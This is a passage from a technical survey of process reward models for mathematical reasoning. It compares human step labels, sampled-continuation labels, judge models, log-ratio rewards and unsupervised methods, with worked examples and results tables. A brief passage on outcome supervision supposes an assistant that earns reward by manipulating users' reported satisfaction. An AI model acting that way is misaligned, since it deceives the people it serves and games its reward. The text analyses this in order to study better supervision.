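This is the loss of the outcome reward model, applied once per step. (For PRM800K, the model predicts one of three labels as a single token after each step, but the principle is the same.) Suppose a model gives the first three steps of trace B scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.10. Its loss is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.11, or about 0.16. If it wrongly gives the third step 0.90, the loss rises to 2.35. An outcome reward model, by contrast, had a lower loss when it gave trace B a high score.

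Ranking whole solutions requires one number per trace. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores:

$$\text{score}=\prod_{t} r_t .$$

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Trace B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The step scores are invented. First-error labelling justifies multiplying them. Annotators judge a step only if every earlier one has passed, so $r_t$ estimates the chance that step $t$ is right given that the earlier steps are. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance that the whole trace is right. The 0.60 for B's last step is a guess, since the model had no training labels for steps after an error, but the product is already low by then.

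Multiplying the step scores also penalises longer solutions, even when their steps are just as sound. Four steps at 0.97 each give 0.89, while twenty give 0.54. Taking the lowest step score avoids this and did nearly as well, at 77.6%. Uesato and colleagues label the first mistake and every step after it as wrong, so each score estimates whether everything so far is correct. The last score therefore covers the whole trace, and no product is needed.

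### What DeepMind found on GSM8K

After discarding unreliable annotations, Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. They used these labels to compare supervising the steps (process supervision) with supervising the answer on a 70-billion-parameter model. They also counted fine-tuning on GSM8K's human-written solutions as process supervision, because it teaches the model every step.

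The most purely outcome-based model started with five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions per problem, was fine-tuned on those with the right answer, and then repeated the cycle. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning. At test time, every model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

The team measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. For example, one solution reached the correct answer but included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

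| Training of the policy | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Reinforcement learning on outcome model's scores | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
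| Human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on process model's scores | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The paper concludes that answer-based and process-based supervision give similar final-answer error, and that answer-based supervision needs far less labelling. It also concludes that supervising answers alone is not enough to produce sound steps. Reinforcement learning on final answers had a trace error of 12.4% at best, compared with 3.8% for the process-based method with the lowest final-answer error.

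The paper's own results qualify the second conclusion. A model that first learned from human solutions and then had reinforcement learning on final answers reached a trace error of 3.7%. The 12.4% therefore applies only to models that never trained on human solutions, and most of the improvement seems to come from those solutions. The evidence for the step labels themselves is weak, because replacing the outcome model with the process model lowered trace error only from 4.4% to 3.5%, or about two of the 200 traces that raters checked for each model.

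The ranges are wide because raters disagreed. The lower figure counts a trace as wrong only if both raters found an error, and the upper figure counts it if either did. The difference between 12.4% and 3.8% has the same direction under both rules (2.1% against 0.5%, and 22.8% against 7.1%), so its direction is credible, though its size is uncertain. In one of five trace errors that the researchers published, a rater had objected to a blank line in a solution the researchers considered correct.

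Agreement was much better on the training labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.915 for locating the first error in the training solutions and 0.34 for judging whole traces in the evaluation. The evaluation raters still agreed 87% of the time, but most of the traces were sound, and a kappa of 0.34 implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a solution with a wrong answer often contains an obvious mistake, while errors in solutions with right answers, which are the ones trace error counts, are subtler.

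Surprisingly, the outcome reward model, which was trained only on whether final answers were right, agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. Part of this gap could be trivial, because a model that has read only a correct first step has no evidence that the solution will fail later. But the pattern also held at the last step, where the two labels differ only if the answer is right and the trace contains an error. The team suspects that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. The model's agreement with the step labels would explain why reinforcement learning on its scores cut trace error to 5.5% without any human solutions beyond the five in the prompt.

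*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) checked every step of reasoning traces that reached the right answer on logic problems. After reinforcement learning on answers alone, 94.6% of steps were valid, compared with 98.2% after training on correct proofs. Because the traces averaged about 50 steps, the 94.6% rate implies nearly three invalid steps per trace.

Uesato and colleagues also expect outcome supervision to look better in mathematics than it would in some other domains. A wrong step in mathematics usually hurts the answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly teaches sound steps. But an assistant rewarded for users' reported satisfaction could do well by manipulating them. If people instead judge each action by itself, the assistant earns no reward from later changes in what the user wants. Uesato and colleagues did not test these claims, and their argument depends on annotators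 being able to recognise manipulative actions.

### What OpenAI found on MATH

Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels: about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions, after removing quality-control items and unfinished work. They fine-tuned both their solver and their reward models from GPT-4 and did not train the solver with reinforcement learning. They tested the reward models with best-of-N selection on 500 MATH problems. Choosing from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model selected a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. It beat the outcome model and majority voting at every N, by a margin that grew with N. On the easiest problems, the outcome model became slightly worse as N rose, because a larger sample was more likely to include a wrong solution that it scored highly. The process model's performance did not decline on these problems, but it still made mistakes,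 such as accepting a solution to a puzzle about swapping coloured balls that had counted only half of the favourable cases.

To rule out memorised problems, the team used 234 questions from American school exams newer than the model's training data.

| | Outcome model | Process model | Majority vote | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 45 |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 60 |
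| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 45 |
| AMC 10/12 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% | 84 |
| All | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% | 234 |

The outcome model's small overall lead over voting comes entirely from the AMC, a mathematics competition. It did worse than voting on all three AP exams, while the process model did better than voting on every exam.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The process model learned from a smaller set of mostly wrong solutions, which the team had chosen because they looked convincing. The outcome model learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many overall. The answer check used to label them also marked solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, a flaw the step labels didn't have.

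Fixing this with human annotators would have been too expensive, so the team used its large process reward model to label data for much smaller models. The small reward models were trained on the same solutions with different labels. One series got step labels up to the first error, another got a single label per solution, "correct" if the large model approved every step, and a third got the result of the answer check. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, and the large model's whole-solution labels gave better results than the answer check. The gap between the second and third series shows the harm done mainly by correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, while the gap between the first two shows the benefit of knowing where the error is. A model's labels are probably more consistent than people's, so this benefit could be smaller with human annotators.

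The team used the same method to estimate how much it helps to choose solutions carefully. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. The team then built a training set in which 80% were the wrong-answer solutions the model rated most convincing, and the rest were the most convincing of those left. Judging by how fast performance rose with the amount of data, this was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions, though this figure also depends on a model's labels. Retraining the selecting model along the way, as the team had done when collecting human labels, was unstable and brought no gain in these experiments.

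### Why the two studies seem to disagree

On GSM8K, the process model's selections had almost the same final-answer error as the outcome model's, 14.1% against 14.8%. On MATH, the process model was clearly better. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between these results to the amount of data. In their small-scale experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly what DeepMind had compared. DeepMind trained its outcome model on about 680,000 solutions (96 for each of some 7,100 problems) and its process model on 1,560. The process model also started from the outcome model's weights, so the comparison measured what a few labels could add to an already good model.

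The benchmarks probably matter as well. In Zheng and colleagues' study, experts found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Those solutions came from later models, but the GSM8K figure suggests that checking the answer on that benchmark is nearly as informative as checking every step, which leaves annotators little to add. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning also depends on the model. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had judges read the full solutions to competition problems with known answers. When a sound proof was required as well as the right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

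### When problems outgrow the annotators

The quality of human step labels depends on how well annotators can follow each step and agree on what counts as a step and as an error. This was fairly easy for GSM8K and MATH problems. According to the PRM800K instructions, an annotator should be able to verify a good step in about 30 seconds. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, which took over 500 hours including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes per step. At this rate, labeling a dataset the size of PRM800K would take some 215,000 hours, or more than a hundred working years.

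Labeling steps is hard even for annotators with advanced training. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, who hesitated over problems they didn't know how to solve until the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts labeled each solution under review, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. For solutions with an error, the first three agreed on its location 66.7% of the time on GSM8K and 47.8% on Omni-MATH. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three of the five experts could agree. The published labels therefore cover the clearer cases, and the agreement rates overstate agreement across all solutions because they leave out the discarded ones.

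Asking annotators for less detail helps somewhat. Dekoninck and colleagues asked 13 judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or nearly qualified for it, for only one verdict per proof. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error subtle enough for one judge to miss is more likely to be missed by the other. When both miss it, they appear to agree, so the true error rate is probably higher.

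Label errors matter more for some reward models than for others. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that process reward models which output only a score were highly sensitive to random flips in PRM800K labels. It adds that labelling long traces costs even more in law and medicine than in mathematics.

Newer reasoning models also make errors harder to define, because they often make a mistake and then correct it. First-error labelling ignores the correction. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three public process reward models on solutions with right answers. The best accepted 98% of the solutions without mistakes but only 88% of those that contained a mistake and its correction. Another accepted 79% and 27%, respectively. These results don't isolate the effect of first-error labelling, because at least one of the models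 was trained on automatic labels. A model that the team trained on PRM800K was too lenient on self-correcting traces, where 36% of the steps it approved were wrong.

Their remedy is to keep labelling after the first error. A step counts as wrong if it builds on a mistake and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. Pandit and colleagues also label every step and give no credit for work that rests on an earlier error. Both rules require annotators to track how later steps depend on earlier ones, which is much harder over a long trace than finding one mistake and stopping. Splitting such traces into steps at blank lines adds to the work, because it produces a great many fragments.

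Few people can read and label reasoning steps at research level. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an automated verifier to find mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes, and human experts might have needed substantial effort to find them. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results with machine-checked proofs in August 2026, its records listed them as "agent-reviewed", according to Kallel and El Louadi (2026) in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no surviving substantive error in those results, but does not claim that people have reconstructed every informal proof. Most reasoning traces lack the proof checker that these results had.

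Models can make annotators' work easier. Partway through their project, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing judges a summary of each proof, in which o4-mini flagged possible gaps but gave no verdict. The judges reported working faster and catching more errors. To check for bias, the team compared the judges' verdicts with o4-mini's own and found no significant change in agreement after introducing the summaries. This comparison can reveal whether judges start copying the model's verdicts, but it can't reveal errors that both the judge and the model miss.

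## Labelling steps automatically from sampled continuations

Expert labels take 16 minutes per step, which makes them too expensive for most projects. A language model and an answer key can produce a cheaper substitute, called a continuation label. The model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and a checker compares the final answers with the key. The step gets a better label when more of the attempts succeed. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) produced the dataset that most later work uses for comparison. They define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is the same as the step's value.

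### From continuations to labels

Suppose the model writes $N$ continuations after step $t$, with final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, and the key gives $a^*$. Two labels are in use:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*],\qquad y_t^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j=a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If five of eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.625 and the hard label is 1. Either can replace the human label $c_t$ in the training loss for a process reward model.

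Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, removed duplicates, and had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight continuations from every step, so a ten-step solution needed 80 continuations. The process produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. To check the labels, the team marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter model writing four continuations per step, the hard labels matched the human labels for 86% of the steps.

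Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used a binary search to reduce the number of continuations needed. Their procedure, OmegaPRM, takes a solution with a wrong answer and samples eight continuations from its midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If all fail, the search moves to the first half. For a solution cut into 16 pieces, this takes four rounds and 32 continuations, compared with 128 for checking every piece. In general, with $k$ continuations per check and $M$ steps, the total falls from order $kM$ to order $k\log M$.

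OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations and searches them for errors. It favours those that went wrong from a point where most others succeeded, because they contain mistakes the model should have avoided. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 by checking every step. Most of this 75-fold gain presumably comes from reusing continuations, because the solutions are too short for binary search alone to explain it.

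Later work adapts the search and sampling to the problem. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, found that first errors tend to come early on hard problems and late on easy ones. Their method therefore starts the search earlier in the solution on hard problems and later on easy ones, and samples more continuations on hard problems. It used 64% less computation than a step-by-step search. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) also adapts the sampling, starting with 6 continuations and using at most 32.

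The early results looked good, though the benchmarks are now dated. Wang and colleagues' reward model reached 44.5% accuracy when choosing among 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. Luo and colleagues report that a Gemini model improved from 51% to 69.4% on the same problems, but majority voting alone reached 67.2%. Their labels added 2.2 points to that, compared with 0.4 for PRM800K's human labels.

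### Why a false step can pass and a valid one fail

The third step of trace B, "A pack costs £2, so the discount is £2", is false, but its value in the invented table is 0.90 because nearly every continuation from it still reaches £6. About seven of eight continuations would succeed, so the hard label is 1 and the soft label is about 0.9. The two sound steps before it have values of 0.70 and 0.80, so the false step gets a higher soft label than either.

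A false step can also be labelled correct because the model later fixes the mistake. Sun and colleagues show a solution with an obvious error in its sixth step, which the model corrects in some continuations to reach the right answer.

The opposite error occurs on hard problems. Suppose a step is valid but the model can finish the solution from there only 5% of the time. There is then a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail and the valid step gets a hard label of 0. In OmegaPRM, such a failure at the midpoint also sends the search into the wrong half of the solution, so it never examines the real error.

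Sampling more continuations reduces one of these errors and increases the other. With 32 continuations, the chance of rejecting that valid step falls to 19%. But if the model repairs a false step 10% of the time, the chance of accepting the false step rises from 57% with eight continuations to 97% with 32. This may be why Wang and colleagues found that their hard labels became less accurate beyond four continuations. Soft labels don't have this problem, and they moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew.

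Guessing makes the labels even less reliable. If a model guesses at random on a question with four options, at least one of eight continuations will reach the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the step is correct.

In all these cases, the label measures the chance that the model finishing the solution will succeed. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a process reward model, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts future success. A perfect problem-solver would produce useless labels, because it could recover from any mistake and so would mark every step before the final answer as correct. A very weak one would mark nearly every step as incorrect. Wang and colleagues also found that a model labelled steps much less accurately if its training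 had left out the questions concerned, so the better labels depended partly on familiarity with the problems.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of mislabelling on the 3,400 expert-marked solutions in ProcessBench, by comparing where the continuations placed the first error with where the experts found it. Labels that placed the error too early came mainly from questions the model rarely solved. Labels that placed it too late were spread more evenly across questions for a Llama model, but for a stronger Qwen model they were concentrated on questions it usually solved, as one would expect if it was repairing earlier mistakes in its continuations.

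### Continuations, a judge and human annotators compared

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared three sources of step labels. They labelled 860,000 solutions by sampling eight continuations per step, then had a 72-billion-parameter general model judge every step of the same solutions. For human labels, they used 264,000 samples from PRM800K. They trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on each dataset and tested whether it could find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The F1 score for this test is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one.

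| Problem set | Continuation labels | Judging model | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.0 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 47.3 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| Average | 40.1 | 46.5 | 56.5 |

Continuation labels did best on the school problems and much worse on the olympiad ones. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on them accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, compared with 95% for the model trained on the judge's labels. This is consistent with the model that generated the continuations often failing to finish hard problems from valid steps. A model trained on the public Math-Shepherd data had the opposite problem, accepting 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but locating only 4% of the errors. Its overall average was 28.9.

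The comparison between continuations and the judge is fairly clean because the solutions were the same. The human labels cover different solutions, all to MATH problems, so some of their advantage could come from the data rather than the annotators. They did, however, have less than a third as many samples and only one source of problems, which makes their lead on olympiad problems more impressive. (The ranking changes when the same models choose among eight solutions, which says more about that test than about the labels.)

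Continuation sampling and the judge make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. A model trained on them clearly outperformed one trained on all the continuation labels and roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels. The team then filtered a larger set from 3 million samples to 1.5 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the result reached an average F1 of 73.5. The filter can't remove errors that both methods miss, so Trace B would pass if the judge accepted "so the discount is £2". The filter probably also removes many hard problems, where continuations are least reliable.

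Researchers disagree about whether to train on hard or soft labels. Luo and colleagues' reward model classified 70.1% of test steps correctly with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering, but hard labels worked much better afterwards. This may be because the filter removes many of the repaired errors, which are labelled fully correct under hard labelling but may score lower under soft labelling. With those errors gone, a soft label of 0.6 on a sound step would mostly add noise. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one success in eight before labelling a step correct, and results got worse as they raised the threshold.

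### Reading step rewards from a log-ratio

Several methods avoid continuations altogether. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train an outcome reward model in a form that also yields a reward for every step. The reward for a whole solution $y$ is

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. Training on solutions marked only by their final answers raises $r$ for right ones and lowers it for wrong ones.

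A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens and can be cut after any step. Let $y_{\le t}$ be the solution up to the end of step $t$, and define the partial sum and the step reward as

$$q_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})},\qquad r_t=q_t-q_{t-1}.$$

Suppose $\pi$ gives a step a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.10. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the step's reward is $0.05\times\log 3$, or about 0.055.

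To see why $q_t$ behaves like a value, fix the first $t$ steps and let the reference model write the rest, $z$. The expected value of $e^{r/\beta}$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]=\frac{\pi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi(z\mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid y_{\le t})}=\frac{\pi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}.$$

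The reference probabilities cancel inside the sum, which leaves the probabilities of all continuations under $\pi$, and those add up to 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

The partial sum therefore equals a kind of average reward over every continuation the reference model might write, computed without sampling any of them. The exponential gives the best continuations more weight. The average approaches the ordinary mean, like a soft label, when $\beta$ is large, and the maximum, like a hard label, when $\beta$ is small. Suppose right continuations have a reward one unit higher than wrong ones. If one continuation in eight is right, then at $\beta=0.05$ $q_t$ is 90% of the way from the wrong reward to the right one, which is close to a hard label.

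The derivation doesn't show that a score between these two extremes is more accurate than either, although Yuan and colleagues argue that it should be. The derivation holds for any pair of language models, trained or untrained, and the average is over rewards the model assigns, which may be wrong. Whether the step rewards are informative depends on what the model learned from the outcome marks. Trace B is marked as a success despite its false step, so training tends to raise that step's probability.

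Using 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, Yuan and colleagues needed 38.8 times less computation for this method than for their own version of Math-Shepherd. In best-of-N selection on MATH, the method's best variant averaged 50.4% accuracy across three solvers and three values of N, compared with 47.8% for the Math-Shepherd version. Further training on continuation labels did not improve results. The model's own accuracy at solving MATH problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8% after it was trained as a scorer.

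A log-ratio can help pick a solution with the right answer without reliably showing where a wrong one fails. Zhang and colleagues tested two public 7-billion-parameter models built with this method on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model locates errors. The models scored 31.2 and 31.3, and both rejected more than half of the error-free solutions even on GSM8K.

### Reading labels from changes in confidence

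Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, use an ordinary outcome reward model, trained to predict the final result after each step. If its prediction after step $t$ is $f_t$, they compute the relative change

$$\Delta_t=\frac{f_{t+1}-f_t}{f_t}$$

and label the new step wrong, along with everything after it, if the change falls to a set threshold. With a threshold of −0.5, a drop from 0.80 to 0.30 counts as an error because the relative change is −0.63. Once the outcome model exists, this works on problems without an answer key.

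Lu and colleagues tested the method on equations whose two sides don't match. At a threshold of −0.5, 85% of the flagged cases were real errors, and the method found 90% of all errors. At −0.9, the figures were 94% and 80%. Mismatched equations are the easiest errors to define, and the method depends on the outcome model's confidence dropping after a bad step. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, a reward model trained on labels from this method averaged 45.7%, below the one trained on continuation labels.

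Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, instead ask how much a step changes a language model's probability of the right answer $A$, compared with $M$ wrong answers $\tilde A_m$:

$$r_i=\log\frac{p(A\mid q,s_i)}{p(A\mid q)}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)}.$$

Here $q$ is the question and $s_i$ is the step. Suppose the correct answer is £6 and £8 is the only wrong answer used. If a step raises the probability of £6 from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of £8 from 0.3 to 0.1, its reward is $\log 3+\log 3$, or about 2.2. The researchers used four wrong answers, mostly sampled from the model itself.

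This method took 84% less time than sampling eight continuations per step and generated 98% fewer tokens. On PRMBench, a benchmark for detecting errors in steps, the resulting reward model scored 58.8, compared with 38.8 for the one trained on continuation labels. Scores for the first steps of a solution were noisy because many steps remained before the answer, and using continuations for only the first step raised the PRMBench score to 60.7. The method needs an answer key and assumes that a model gives the answer a higher probability when the reasoning is sound. B's third step also violates that assumption, since it would probably score highly for supplying the number that makes £6 likely.

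### Correcting noisy labels

Another approach keeps continuation labels but tries to correct for the ability of the model that produced them. Ding and colleagues estimate how often the model solves each question from scratch. They then divide the soft label, the fraction of continuations from a step that succeed, by that rate and cap the result at 1. If the model solves a question 60% of the time but 30% of its continuations from a given step succeed, the label is 0.5. They apply this correction to the steps just before the apparent error, where late detection is most likely, and use hard labels elsewhere.

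They also reduce the number of continuations needed. On questions the model usually solves, they sample continuations only for solutions with wrong answers and count every step of a solution with the right answer as correct. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the teacher, the method used 6% of the usual inference compute and raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1. Zhang and colleagues found a similar score with human labels, although the training set-ups differed. The shortcut assumes that solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning are rare on easy questions. Any that occur, as in trace B, enter the training data as examples of good reasoning.

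Sun and colleagues use a similar ratio, dividing the success rate after a step by the rate before any steps, and accept the step if the ratio exceeds 0.5. For B's third step, the ratio is 0.90 to 0.60, or 1.5, so it passes. Adjusting for the teacher's ability helps with hard problems, where the success rate can be low even after valid steps, but it can't detect a false step that raises the success rate.

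*FreePRM* (2025) needs neither continuations nor step labels. As *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes it, the method labels steps according to whether the final answer was right. To reduce the effect of wrong labels, the reward model divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a buffer for doubtful labels. If it gives B's third step 0.1 for right, 0.5 for wrong and 0.4 for the buffer, and the step is labelled "right", the loss is 2.30 without the buffer and 0.69 with it. Training therefore pushes the model less strongly towards rating the step as right. The method assumes that the model can identify doubtful labels.

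A small number of human labels can anchor a larger number of outcome labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the reward model predicts two probabilities for each step: a break probability $\alpha_t$, that the step spoils reasoning that was valid so far, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, that it fixes an earlier error. The probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

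$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

If the reasoning so far is valid with probability 0.9, the break probability is 0.5 and the repair probability is 0.1, then the probability that the reasoning is valid after the next step is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. Human labels train $p_t$, the probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$, at individual steps. Outcome labels directly train only the last probability, but they also influence earlier steps because each probability is calculated from the one before it. Allowing for repair suits models that correct their own mistakes.

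Gan and colleagues used 20% of PRM800K and three outcome-marked examples for every human-labelled one. They report average improvements over Zhang and colleagues' filtered model of 5.6% in a step-by-step search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. Their method assumes that a right answer and sound reasoning coincide at the end of a trace, but a judging model had already removed many of the outcome-marked examples where they don't.

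### Training without an answer key

In May 2026, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, dispensed with both human labels and answer keys. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and read off the probability that a language model assigns to that sign. The score for placing the first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j)=\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}+\log p_j^{-},$$

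and the score for a solution without errors is the sum of $\log p_t^{+}$ over all its steps. Suppose the model gives a plus after the four steps of trace B probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. An error at the third step scores −0.72 and a flawless solution scores −1.82, so the method puts the error where it belongs. Unlike a continuation label, this score has no direct connection with reaching £6.

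The team scores several solutions together, using the proposed labels for earlier solutions as examples for later ones, and trains a reward model to propose the error positions with the highest joint score. This score can become very high when every solution gets the same label, right or wrong, so the researchers added a correction. They also added a term that keeps the reward model from becoming certain too early. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for the same model with human labels.

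The method used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the solutions from PRM800K without their labels. It raised F1 on every part of ProcessBench over a baseline that scored each solution separately with the same model.

| Problem set | Separate scoring | Trained on joint scores |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

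The average of 48.4 is higher than the 40.1 that Zhang and colleagues obtained from continuation labels, although their reward model was half the size, and well below the 73.5 of their filtered model. The method depends entirely on the language model's ability to recognise errors. Joint scoring can make its judgements more consistent, but if the solutions contain an error that the model tends to accept as correct, consistency will only reinforce the error, and there is no answer key to reveal it.

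## Whether step rewards are needed, and which quantity they should measure

Expert labels, sampled continuations and judging models all take labour or computation, so it matters whether steps need their own rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that they don't under certain conditions, which suit board games better than language models. Under these conditions, a learner who sees only the total reward of each trace needs more data than one who sees a reward for every step, but only by a polynomial factor in the number of steps, meaning a fixed power such as the cube. An exponential factor, which might double with every extra step, would grow much faster.

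### Recovering step rewards from totals

In this setting, an old policy has produced a fixed set of traces with $H$ steps each. Every step earns a hidden reward that depends only on the current state and the step taken, and the data contain only each trace's total reward. The learner must find a better policy from these data.

Jia and colleagues start with a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. On half of the data, they choose the candidate whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. They use it to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, then pass that half to any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

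The risk is that the new policy visits states that the old one hardly ever reached, where the fitted rewards could be badly wrong. A coverage coefficient measures this risk:

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{old}}(s,a)}.$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that the new policy reaches state $s$ and takes step $a$, and $d^{\text{old}}(s,a)$ is the same probability for the old policy. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and the state is just the step number. If the old policy chooses each option with probability 1/2 and the new one always takes the first, $C$ is 2. The same ratio for whole traces is $2^{20}$, because the old policy produces the new one's trace only about once in a million attempts.

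The main theorem needs only the small coefficient. With $n$ traces, total rewards between 0 and 1, and $|\mathcal R|$ candidate reward functions, the error in a policy's predicted reward is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a given accuracy, doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the required data by eight.

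The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. A fitted reward function might be 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on a later one, so that the totals look right. A new policy could then take the first step and avoid the second. The change of trajectory measure lemma bounds the resulting error by using the states in between. Many histories lead to the same state, and what happens afterwards depends only on that state. If the accumulated error varied a lot between these histories, the later errors couldn't cancel it every time. So if the totals are accurate, the accumulated error must be nearly constant across the histories reaching any state the old policy often visits. For rarely visited states, $C$ limits how much more often the new policy can visit them. Switching policies then multiplies the mean squared error of the totals by at most about $H^3C$.

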